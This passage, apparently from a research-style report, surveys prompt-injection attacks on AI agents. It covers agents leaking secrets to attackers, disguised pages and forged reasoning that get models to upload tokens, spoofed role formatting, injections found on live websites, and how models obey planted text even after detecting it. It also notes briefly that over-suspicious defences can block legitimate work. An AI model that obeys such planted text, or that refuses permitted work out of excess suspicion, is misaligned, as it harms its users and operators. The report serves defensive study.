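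Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, all from 2025. They used ten attack texts, each with and without the database's table names. They tested these with five routine questions and three sizes of database. They counted a trial as a success only if the right data reached the attacker's address. The table gives the average number of routine questions per successful theft, with ranges covering the three databases.

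| Model | Attacker knows the table names | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no thefts | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

Hiding the table names helped only a little with the most vulnerable models. Using a strong model as the orchestrator did not protect the system either. When Naik and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini for the other agents, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator could no longer recognise its purpose. The attack also worked on Sonnet itself about once in every 78 to 500 questions in a version without the email agent, where the planted instruction was to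 copy private data into the public table.

The experiment assumes that the attacker can write to the public table but doesn't specify how. A junior employee or a customer filing a complaint might be able to. No monitor checked the messages between agents. The stolen data were social security numbers, but a password in the private table could have been stolen the same way.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and tried 14 routes of attack, with 50 attack texts for each. The average success rate was 43% for the four routes through tool outputs (which included retrieved documents and tool descriptions), 31% for the four routes between agents, and 19% for text typed in by the user. On these figures, messages from other agents deserve at least as much suspicion as messages from users.

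These rates are probably closer to a worst case than to a typical one. Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported each route's rate for the model that did worst. They also kept revising attack texts that failed. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role, even if no secret was involved. The most successful route between agents, at 36%, starts with an agent the attacker has already compromised, so that figure doesn't measure an outsider's chance of getting from a document to the last agent.

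One defence they propose is for agents to sign their messages cryptographically and attach a record of which agents contributed. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but if a stranger's document has steered that agent, the stranger's instruction will carry a valid signature. The operator therefore still has to trace who can write what the sending agent reads.

### What people have planted on the open web

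The chain from a website to an agent matters more because people do write instructions for agents on websites. In the largest measurement, Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 typical phrases, then checked the matches for genuine instructions to an AI system. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions, about 87% of which were invisible to human visitors.

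Site operators had written 80.6% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had placed on a site, such as job advertisements, and only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar posts by users. The most common purpose was to make an AI system produce rubbish, and many site owners were trying to protect their content or detect bots. Of all 15,387 instructions, 13 were attempts to obtain confidential information, nine for the system prompt and four for secrets.

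These counts are a minimum because the search relied on known English phrases and the archive leaves out most pages behind a login. An average for the whole web is also a poor guide to a source whose writers have something to gain. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* cites a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real CVs, over a thousand times the rate for web pages. In the paper's own GitHub measurements, the most common use of hidden text was by projects coordinating their own agents, so hidden text is not necessarily hostile.

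Google searched several editions of Common Crawl and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It found a small number of mostly crude attempts at data theft, and the example it published was a website author's experiment. It reported that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no counts, so the rise may be from a very low base.

In the same month, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten instructions that Forcepoint had found on live sites, nine of them hidden from visitors. One directed the agent to make a $5,000 PayPal payment, and the visible one contained a command to delete files. Another, in an HTML comment, was an instruction for any AI assistant reading the page to send its secret API key. That comment also mentioned a "flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking exercise, so it may have been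 part of a puzzle. Other security companies have found text written for criminal purposes. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that Zscaler found sites designed to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes a scam advertisement with 24 separate attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it.

None of these reports confirms that anyone stole a secret this way. Sewani writes that every case ends with an agent carrying out a real action, but he identifies no agent that obeyed and no victim. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says it knows of no confirmed success against an ad-checking agent in actual use. Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would follow the instructions they had collected. They put 100 of these instructions into pages in four formats and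 asked 13 models to summarize each page. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models reading plain text, the format that Saxton's software produced. The models had no tools and no secrets, so none of these runs could have led to a theft.

The Downloads file comes closest, because Forever Security found it on a customer's computer and it was written to steal session tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before any serious damage. A scan of web pages could not have found a completed theft, because the evidence would be in the agent's transcripts or in the records of the service that accepted the stolen secret.

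## Why text the agent reads can act as an instruction

The people on the operator's list can all put text in front of the agent, but whether any of them can steer it depends on how the model distinguishes instructions from other text it reads. The wording alone doesn't settle this, because "Delete the old branch" is an instruction when the user types it but only text to read when it appears in a stranger's issue comment.

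### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

*Role tags* separate the parts of an agent's context and label each part as coming from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. Many models have another tag for the reasoning they write before an answer. The token sequences used as tags differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes, but the roles are much the same.

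The tags are supposed to show how much authority text has as well as where it came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to respect such a ranking, which they called the *instruction hierarchy*, and developers now commonly do so. If the user has asked only for a summary and a web page contains an instruction to upload a file, a model that has learned the hierarchy should write the summary and not upload the file.

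Role tags identify the channel text arrived through, not who wrote it. All 40 of the day's issue comments could arrive in one tool result under one tag, whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote them. An email that the user pastes into the chat arrives under the user's tag. Even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would give that email the user's authority, unless it had some other way to distinguish the email from the user's own words.

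### A learned preference and an enforced permission

Training a model on the instruction hierarchy only makes some outputs more probable than others. Those probabilities still depend on everything in the context, including the text that the hierarchy is meant to give low priority. An operating system's permission check, by contrast, gives the same answer however a request is worded.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) that modern models mark the boundaries between messages with special tokens that only the surrounding software can insert. If a stranger types the same characters into a comment, the software converts them to ordinary text. The true source of every message can therefore always be recovered from the context, and a very small network could do this by finding the last genuine boundary and reading the role after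 it.

Large models don't reliably learn to use tags to identify where text came from, because their training rarely requires it. In ordinary conversations, short requests come from users and blocks of structured data come from tools, so a model that relies on the style of the text will be right almost as often as one that relies on the tags. The methods give different answers only when somebody, such as an attacker, puts user-like text in a tool result.

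How well the training works varies widely between models. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in a structured data format or in plain prose, with one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Every model met the requirements at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the requirements conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model. Even 96% would be too low for a security control such as a file permission. The tests used harmless disagreements between operator and user, so they don't directly measure how models treat text from tools.

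### The role-confusion experiments

When a model follows an injected command, it may have misidentified the command as the user's, or it may have identified the true source and followed the command anyway. The output is the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's internals.

For each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it uses to predict what comes next. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to predict some property of the token. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict its role. For a token *t* with hidden state h_t, they define

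Userness(t) = P(user | h_t),

which is the probability that the probe gives to the user role. They define equivalent scores for the other roles.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took passages of web text that were neither instructions nor dialogue and wrapped each one in each of five role tags. Because the words were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on the hidden states. Ordinary conversations would not have worked as training data. Text in user tags nearly always sounds like a user, so the probe could have relied on writing style instead of the tag.

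The first test of the probes used a short conversation about gardening and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with the correct tags and 83% with every tag removed. When the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, the reasoning still scored 85% for the reasoning role and only 2% for the user role.

Next, to recreate the situation an agent faces, they put user messages from 200 real conversations in tool tags and ran them through four open models. Average Userness ranged from 76% to 88% across the models, and the score for the tool role never went above 20%. If the tags had determined how the models represented the text, Userness would have been near zero. The probes had not been trained to detect the style of user messages, yet they gave high Userness scores to text written in that style. Ye and colleagues conclude that these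 models represent "tagged as user" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way, and that the style outweighs the tag when the two conflict. They call this *role confusion*.

One experiment tested whether this confusion helps attackers steal secrets. Agents with access to a shell and a local .env file, where programs often keep their secrets, were asked to summarise web pages. The pages were 100 Wikipedia articles with text hidden in them. In one version, the hidden text was a standard injection, a command written as if by the user to upload the file to an outside server. The other version followed the same command with a paragraph of forged reasoning, which imitated the model's own reasoning style and concluded that the upload was allowed.

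The standard injection succeeded in 0–2% of trials on most of the OpenAI models tested, and in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With the forged reasoning, success rose to 56–70% on all of them. Ye and colleagues counted any attempt to upload the file, even if the upload didn't finish, so these rates measure how often the injection steered the agent, not how often the file was stolen.

The models seem to have responded more to the style of the forged reasoning than to its argument. In a related test with harmful chat requests, forgeries with absurd justifications worked about as well as those with plausible ones (60% against 63%). When another model reworded the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the target model's mannerisms, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

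Ye and colleagues also measured confusion and success together. They wrote 212 templates that presented the same upload command in different ways, some of which simply stated that the text came from the user. They measured Userness only on the command's own words, then sampled 1,000 attempts on an agent. The agent obeyed in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest, and the rate rose nearly steadily between them. Because the probe reads the hidden states before the model writes anything, it could in principle raise an alarm before the agent acts.

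This is the best direct evidence on why injections work, but it has limits. The probes cover four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish sources better. A linear probe finds only information the model stores in a simple form, so it could miss a correct record of the source stored some other way. The 1,000 attempts reuse 212 templates, so they are not 1,000 independent tests. A template that raises Userness may also make the command more convincing for some other reason, although the relationship held when Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each template claimed.

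A model can resist an injection because it correctly treats the text as data, or because the text resembles attacks seen in training. Ye and colleagues think current models mostly do the latter, which would explain the low success rates of standard injections. If they are right, a model with a 1% failure rate on known injections may do far worse against one written in an unfamiliar style, so published test scores may overstate its resistance. Models will probably learn to reject forged reasoning too, but remain vulnerable to newer kinds of attack.

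### Formatting and position also count

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues reported that the newer models they tested rely on structure as well as style to judge who sent a piece of text. Structure here means anything that looks like the end of one message and the start of another, even if it is ordinary text and not a genuine tag. When the researchers asked models who had sent a snippet, misleading wording rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation formatting did. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with the wording.

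Edelman and colleagues then combined both cues in text planted in tool results, using the workplace tasks in AgentDojo, the test environment that Hofer and colleagues also used. Models sometimes refuse a malicious task no matter who asks, so they first measured how often each model carried out the malicious tasks when the real user requested them.

| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when planted in a tool result |
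|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For four of the six models, it made almost no difference whether the request came from the user or a tool result. The test let the attacker put any characters into the tool result, so software that removes or alters suspicious characters might have stopped some of these attacks. The result is still evidence against the idea that recent models have learned to check the tags.

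Training a model to resist one cue also does little to protect it against the other. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading wording, and it then handled new examples very well. Its accuracy improved only slightly on a few kinds of imitation formatting, and not at all on imitations of its own format. Training against imitation formatting gave no protection against misleading wording. In a tiny model built for the study, training against misleading wording made imitation formatting more effective, because the model had switched from one unreliable cue to another.

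The position of text in the context has its own effect on whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out that a system prompt differs from a tool result in three ways: it comes first, it has a different tag, and it usually reads like a policy. They varied these separately in 1,080 harmless scenarios, such as one where five sources each required a different style for the names in a data file, and collected 1.89 million replies from 14 open models.

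When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72–95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, the models followed the earlier one only 23–63% of the time. Every Qwen model usually followed a later line over an operator's policy in the system message, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy, counting only the replies in which the model took an action. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the same policy less often when it was in the system message than when it was labelled text at the start of a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points, even though the system role is supposed to give text more authority.

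The models also rarely flagged a two-way conflict or hedged, doing so in at most 2.9% of replies by the study's keyword search. Someone who reads only the agent's answers would therefore seldom learn that it had followed a line in a tool result instead of the operator.

None of these conflicts was an attack, and the study covers no closed models. The study still helps explain what an author controls. A stranger who comments on an issue can't choose the role tag, but he chooses his wording and formatting, and may influence where his text appears.

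### Harmless text can have the same effect

If models confuse data with instructions in general, they should sometimes obey text that nobody meant as an attack. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks this with a test called DistractionIF. Each item has one real task, such as translating or tidying a document. The document contains three stray remarks of the kind found in real files, such as an editor's note or a leftover request for a certain output format. A model passes only if it completes the task correctly and acts on none of the remarks.

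In the Qwen3 family, larger models did worse. Without a separate reasoning step, the pass rate fell from 66% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 38% for the 235-billion-parameter model. A pass also requires doing the task, so the small model's higher rate can't come from doing nothing. Su and colleagues think larger models infer more intention from a document and try to be helpful. Reasoning made the smaller standard models worse but improved three models that use only part of their network for each token. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, raised scores by up to 15.5%.

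This result gives reason to doubt that more capable models will learn to separate data from instructions without specific training. It doesn't show that small models are safer, though. Hofer and colleagues' attacks succeeded far more often against a small open model than against GPT-5, and resisting deliberate attacks may require different training from resisting stray notes.

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat the user's own words as part of a document. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models on messages in which a user asks for an edit, pastes some text, and types a casual remark on the next line. Every model sometimes included the remark in the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. An extra blank line didn't help. Explicit markers around the pasted text reduced the error significantly in 19 of the 20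 models, and with GPT-5.6 Sol the rate fell from 32% to about 12%. Marking where text came from is worth doing, but it still depends on the model using the marks.

### Whether an internal warning leads to resistance

Several groups have found that they can tell from a model's hidden states when it has just read an injection. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained linear probes on eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injected attack. They scored the probes by the probability of ranking a random injected case above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The probes scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on attacks, tasks and system prompts that were not in their training data.

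The agents still obeyed many of the attacks. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, highlight an analysis by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had detected it. In 47% of these turns, the model's written reasoning explicitly identified the risk, but its next action did nothing to guard against it. In another 31%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. So detecting an injection with the probe does not mean the model will resist it. Dong and colleagues call this the *knowledge–action gap*.

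This is consistent with the role-confusion results, because the two kinds of probe measure different things. A model can detect a directive in a tool result and still treat it as if it came from the user. Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared five internal signals on the same 2,000 attacks per model and found that the signals split along this line. One detector, trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones, scored 0.90 on the attacks that failed against a Qwen model but only 0.64 on those that succeeded. Another, which measures how far the model's attention has shifted from the user's request, scored 0.69 on the failures and 0.95 on the successes. A detector's overall score can therefore hide poor performance on the successful attacks, which matter most. The study used adapted versions of the five methods, so it doesn't fairly rank the originals.

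Information in a model's hidden states may not drive its behaviour. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, showed this in Qwen-2.5-7B. A probe could tell whether a command was an instruction or data, even when the researchers reversed the formatting cues it was trained on. They then replaced the part of the hidden state that encodes this difference with the same part from another prompt. This never changed which tool the model chose when they did it in layers 8 to 16, but it changed the choice in 82–98% of cases in layers 18 to 22. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding their most accurate probe direction to the hidden states barely increased compliance with the system prompt, while adding the average of four less accurate directions raised it from 13% to 53%.

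Making the model act on the signal can narrow the gap. When Dong and colleagues' probe detected an injection, the software started the model's reasoning with a short passage about not following injected instructions. This reduced the success rate of difficult AgentDojo attacks from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. On normal tasks, the smaller model did slightly better than before and the larger one slightly worse. The attacks were not designed to defeat the combined defence. The defence also requires access to the model's hidden states, so an operator who uses a closed model, rather than running an open one, has to rely on the provider. Edelman and colleagues note that Anthropic uses probes of this kind with Claude Opus 5.

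### When the task is to follow the text

Even a model that could perfectly identify the source of every word would have trouble with a common request to install a program by following the steps on its web page. The steps are to download a package, create a settings file, put an access token in it and run a command to test the connection. These are all instructions in text from a tool, and an agent that refuses to follow such instructions can't do the job. If someone who can edit the page adds a harmful step, it will look much like the others, and knowing that they all came from a web page won't help the agent pick it out.

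The hierarchy's rule that an agent should treat tool text as information, not commands, works well for summaries. It doesn't fit this task, because the user has authorized the agent to follow some of the page's instructions. The agent has to judge whether the user's request covers a particular step, but the user may not know which steps are necessary, and often asked the agent for that reason. A step that handles a secret isn't suspicious in itself, since many programs need a key to run.

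Yu and colleagues define the role of a piece of text by the agent's task. If an email asks for a database to be deleted, an agent summarising the email should report the request and leave the database alone. If the user had told the agent to do what the email says, the same words would be an instruction to carry out. Even when an agent shouldn't obey an embedded instruction, it may be wrong to ignore it. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes between ignoring such text, processing it as data, and executing it. For example, an agent translating an issue comment should translate the sentence that tells the reader to post his settings, without acting on it.

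Defences that make a model suspicious of all instructions in what it reads can also stop it from doing useful work. Gupta and Tembey cite AgentDyn, a test with changing environments, which found that defences that did well on fixed tests could also reject helpful instructions from outside. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that treats every upload as a possible theft will also hesitate over uploads the user wants, and that the model then decides what is allowed instead of the user.

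The issue-answering agent routinely has to follow instructions in the text it reads. A good bug report contains steps to reproduce the fault, often with commands, and an agent investigating the bug has to run some of them. Tool descriptions contain instructions for calling each tool, and a project's guide may include rules for formatting a reply. On the diagram of who can influence the agent, the operator should mark every source whose instructions the agent is supposed to carry out. Anyone who writes these sources may be able to steer the agent without deceiving the model about who they are.

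## Whether telling the model to keep a secret protects it

The usual safeguard for a secret in a system prompt is a sentence telling the model not to reveal it. For the issue-answering agent, the operator might write that the repository token is confidential and must never appear in a comment. This instruction is easy to write, and the instruction hierarchy gives it priority over anything a stranger posts. But the model may not follow it, so the operator needs experiments to know how much protection it gives.

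In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested such a sentence. They built a small agent to summarise a web page. Its context held a session token and a rule against revealing the token to the user or sending it anywhere except one named, trusted server. The attacker controlled only the text of the page. The token was a canary that unlocked nothing, and the tools were imitations that recorded each request without carrying it out, so no data could leave the machine.

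In each trial, the agent took one step. It could post data to an address or finish, and it could write a message to the user either way. Rahman and Kim counted a leak if the agent posted the token to any host except the trusted one, or put it in the message.

The researchers also ran every trial as a matched pair, once with a clean page and once with a poisoned page that contained the attack. An attack succeeded only if the agent kept the token on the clean page and leaked it on the poisoned one. Without the clean run, every attack would seem to work on an agent that habitually copied its whole configuration into summaries. Because the models' outputs are partly random, an agent that sometimes leaked without being attacked could still produce an occasional false success. Such false successes can't have mattered much for OpenAI's gpt-4o, the strongest model in the study, because it leaked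 in none of its first 200 trials.

### Plain attacks and disguised ones

Those 200 trials covered ten classes of plainly worded attack, 20 trials each. They included a direct order to send the token, an order hidden in the page's code, a claim that a newer policy had replaced the old one, and an urgent message that claimed to come from an IT auditor. None of the trials produced a leak, so the true leak rate for these pages is probably below 1.9%, the top of the 95% confidence interval. The smaller gpt-4o-mini leaked in 10% of trials, with all the leaks coming from one class of attack, and Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 19.5%.

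Rahman and Kim then wrote pages with the same goal that never mentioned disclosure. Some presented the token as a required field in a routine data-handling step, such as an integrity check or a configuration setting. Others gave the attacker's host a name resembling the trusted one. Against gpt-4o, two of these pages succeeded in every trial, the two with look-alike hosts succeeded in 40% and 70% of trials, one succeeded in 10%, and two never did. The average success rate, including a plain control page, was 40%.

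In one trial with a look-alike host, gpt-4o's message described the destination as trusted. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model mistook the planted text for part of its task, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

Five of the six models leaked the secret much more often on the disguised pages than on the plain attacks. Gemma 2 9B's leak rate rose from 22% to 86%, while Mistral 7B's, already 26% on the plain attacks, barely changed. The pages that worked also differed between models. One page always worked on gpt-4o but never on gpt-4o-mini, and another worked 85% of the time on gpt-4o-mini but never on gpt-4o.

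All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and four of them are small, so these rates are not estimates for an agent built today. They are still a reason to be careful with tests, because a model can leak nothing under ten kinds of obvious attack yet leak every time when the attacker describes the same action differently.

A follow-up experiment suggests that gpt-4o became cautious because of security vocabulary in the attacker's page, which an attacker can leave out. Rahman and Kim took a disguised page that worked and changed only the name of the requested field and the short reason for it. gpt-4o leaked the token in 10 of 10 trials with the original name, in 10 of 40 with names for arbitrary identifiers, and in none of 20 with names that described the token as a credential.

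### What the rule contributed

Rahman and Kim tested the effect of the confidentiality rule by removing it. The plain attacks still never worked on gpt-4o, so something other than the rule must have been stopping them. The disguised attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time with the rule and 38.1% without it.

That difference of 6 percentage points is smaller than the variation between identical runs. With the rule in place, the same disguised pages leaked the token in 64 of 160 trials in the first experiment and 51 of 160 in this one, a difference of 8 points. (The paper gives this difference as about 13 points, apparently because the counts differ by 13 trials.) The rule may still have helped a little. If the trials are independent, the results are consistent, within sampling error, with anything from a slight increase in leaks to a reduction of about 17 points.

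Rahman and Kim got much better results with a different rule, which forbade the agent to sign, encode, log, append or transmit the token "in any form". With that rule, gpt-4o leaked the token in none of 120 trials. When they kept the list of forbidden actions but dropped the phrase "in any form", it leaked in 39 of 80 trials (48.8%). The numbers of trials differ between conditions and may reflect different mixes of pages, so these results don't establish that a partial list is worse than a general rule, or that the model takes everything off the list as allowed.

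An operator who writes a confidentiality rule should therefore include a broad clause, but the zero is less reassuring than it looks, because Rahman and Kim wrote the attack pages before the broad rule and nobody then tried to write pages that would get around it. They did try some new disguises, but these had already failed under the weaker rule, so they couldn't test the broad one.

The token in the experiment also had no use in the agent's task, which makes a total ban easy to follow. The issue-answering agent has to send its token to the code-hosting site with every authenticated request, so its rule would need an exception for that site. The look-alike hosts exploited this kind of exception.

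The models could recognise the disguised attacks. Rahman and Kim gave the pages to gpt-4o-mini and asked it only whether each one contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or send a secret. It flagged all 80 disguised pages and no clean ones, although it had leaked the secret on most of the disguised pages when acting as an agent. The prompt named the behaviour to look for, so the perfect score is an upper bound. Like the results from the probes that Dong and colleagues trained, this shows that detecting an attack and resisting it are separate abilities.

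Written rules can achieve more when the danger is a confusing task rather than a hostile page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, in which agents sometimes sent data or money where they shouldn't. A written policy on when to stop and ask the user reduced unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, from 38.0% to 7.4% and data exfiltration from 14.1% to 8.8%. For GPT-6 Astra, the exfiltration rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai service improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests from users. Neither result concerns secrecy rules under attack, but both suggest that system prompts can have some effect.

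### The same attacks on ChatGPT

Rahman and Kim also tried four attack pages on the ChatGPT product, three of them from the disguised set. They gave it a fake secret in conversation, put the pages on the public web and asked for summaries. ChatGPT kept the secret in all 48 valid trials. It summarised three of the pages and ignored the planted instruction. For the fourth, which used an "account recovery" story, it explicitly refused.

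The contrast with the gpt-4o API is large, but the experiment can't explain it. ChatGPT may have been running a different model, its browsing tool may have removed the planted text, or a separate classifier or stricter system prompt may have stopped the attacks. The ChatGPT test was also easier to pass, because it counted only secrets that appeared in the reply, whereas the laboratory agent could also post data to an outside address. And 48 trials without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4%. Still, an operator shouldn't infer the security of his own agent from the behaviour of a product by the same company, or the reverse.

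### How many wordings an attacker needs

A page's success depended heavily on its exact wording. Rahman and Kim took the two disguised pages that always worked on gpt-4o, rewrote each one five times, and ran ten trials per rewrite. Success rates for the first page's rewrites ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. Rates for the second page's rewrites ranged from 0% to 70% and averaged 14%.

An attacker who can try several wordings needs only one to work. For the first page, Rahman and Kim calculate that the chance of at least one success is 52% with one wording, 82% with two and 96% with three. These figures are higher than a reader might expect. If each try had an independent 52% chance, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries would be

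1 − (1 − 0.52)^k,

which gives 77% for two tries and 89% for three.

The difference comes from drawing the wordings from a pool of only five without repeats. The paper doesn't list the five success rates, but 0%, 0%, 60%, 100% and 100% would reproduce its average, its standard deviation and every point on its curve. With those rates, only three of the ten possible pairs of wordings can fail. The two 0% wordings together always fail, and each 0% wording paired with the 60% one fails 40% of the time, so the overall chance of failure is (1 + 0.4 + 0.4)/10, or 18%. With three wordings, the only one of the ten possible combinations that can fail is both 0% wordings plus the 60% one. It fails 40% of the time, so the overall chance of failure is 4%.

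The same five rates give quite different curves under other assumptions about the attacker:

| Tries | Different wordings from the five | A new wording each time from a large pool with the same mix | One wording, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 57% |
| 3 | 96% | 89% | 59% |

The middle column better represents an attacker who keeps writing new versions of the page. The last column shows that an attacker gains little by repeating a wording that has failed, because most of the uncertainty is about whether a wording works at all.

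The 96% is also specific to the more successful of the two pages. The other page's five rates average 14% with a maximum of 70%, so one must be 70% and the other four zero. Rahman and Kim's method then gives 14%, 28% and 42% for one, two and three wordings. Both pages were in the experiment because they had already worked. When Rahman and Kim wrote 13 pages around new disguises, none succeeded in 130 trials altogether. The curve therefore applies to an attacker who rewords a working page, and it leaves out the effort of finding that page. Other attackers can skip that effort, though, once somebody publishes a working page.

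These tries are rewordings of one attack by one author. An agent's exposure from reading many texts by different authors needs a separate calculation.

### Where current models stand

Newer models resist indirect injection far better than gpt-4o did with Rahman and Kim's pages, and on tests with more varied attacks. The most widely reported of these tests is from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them. It covers agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer, and measures the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. The Anthropic figures below are from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the OpenAI figures are from the Astra system card.

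| Model | Success within 15 attempts, Anthropic's comparison | Success within 15 attempts, OpenAI's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol had different results in the two comparisons, so the attacks or settings must have differed, and the 8.5% for Astra can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's figure for Astra is for a version with safeguards enabled.

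Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. Anthropic has since released two more models, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the Opus figures no longer describe its latest models.

OpenAI also attacks its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful injections. The share of GPT-Red's indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

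OpenAI's own results depended heavily on the test. In another experiment, the company gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board filled with instructions to misbehave, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had resisted 96% of GPT-Red's attacks, followed the board's instructions in 52% of runs, while Astra never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so 52% isn't a typical rate, but a real attacker would also revise their text until it worked.

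The success rate of attacks also depends on the type of agent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

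Safeguards made a bigger difference in Anthropic's browser extension. Anthropic found that 8.0% of its attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. These rates are shares of all attacks, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be higher than 1.4%. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software. An operator who builds an agent on the bare API should check which of these safeguards it includes before relying on figures that depend on them.

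An average success rate per attempt does not reliably predict the success rate over many attempts. In an earlier Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some scenarios were easy to attack and almost every attack failed in others, much as some of Rahman and Kim's wordings always worked and others never did.

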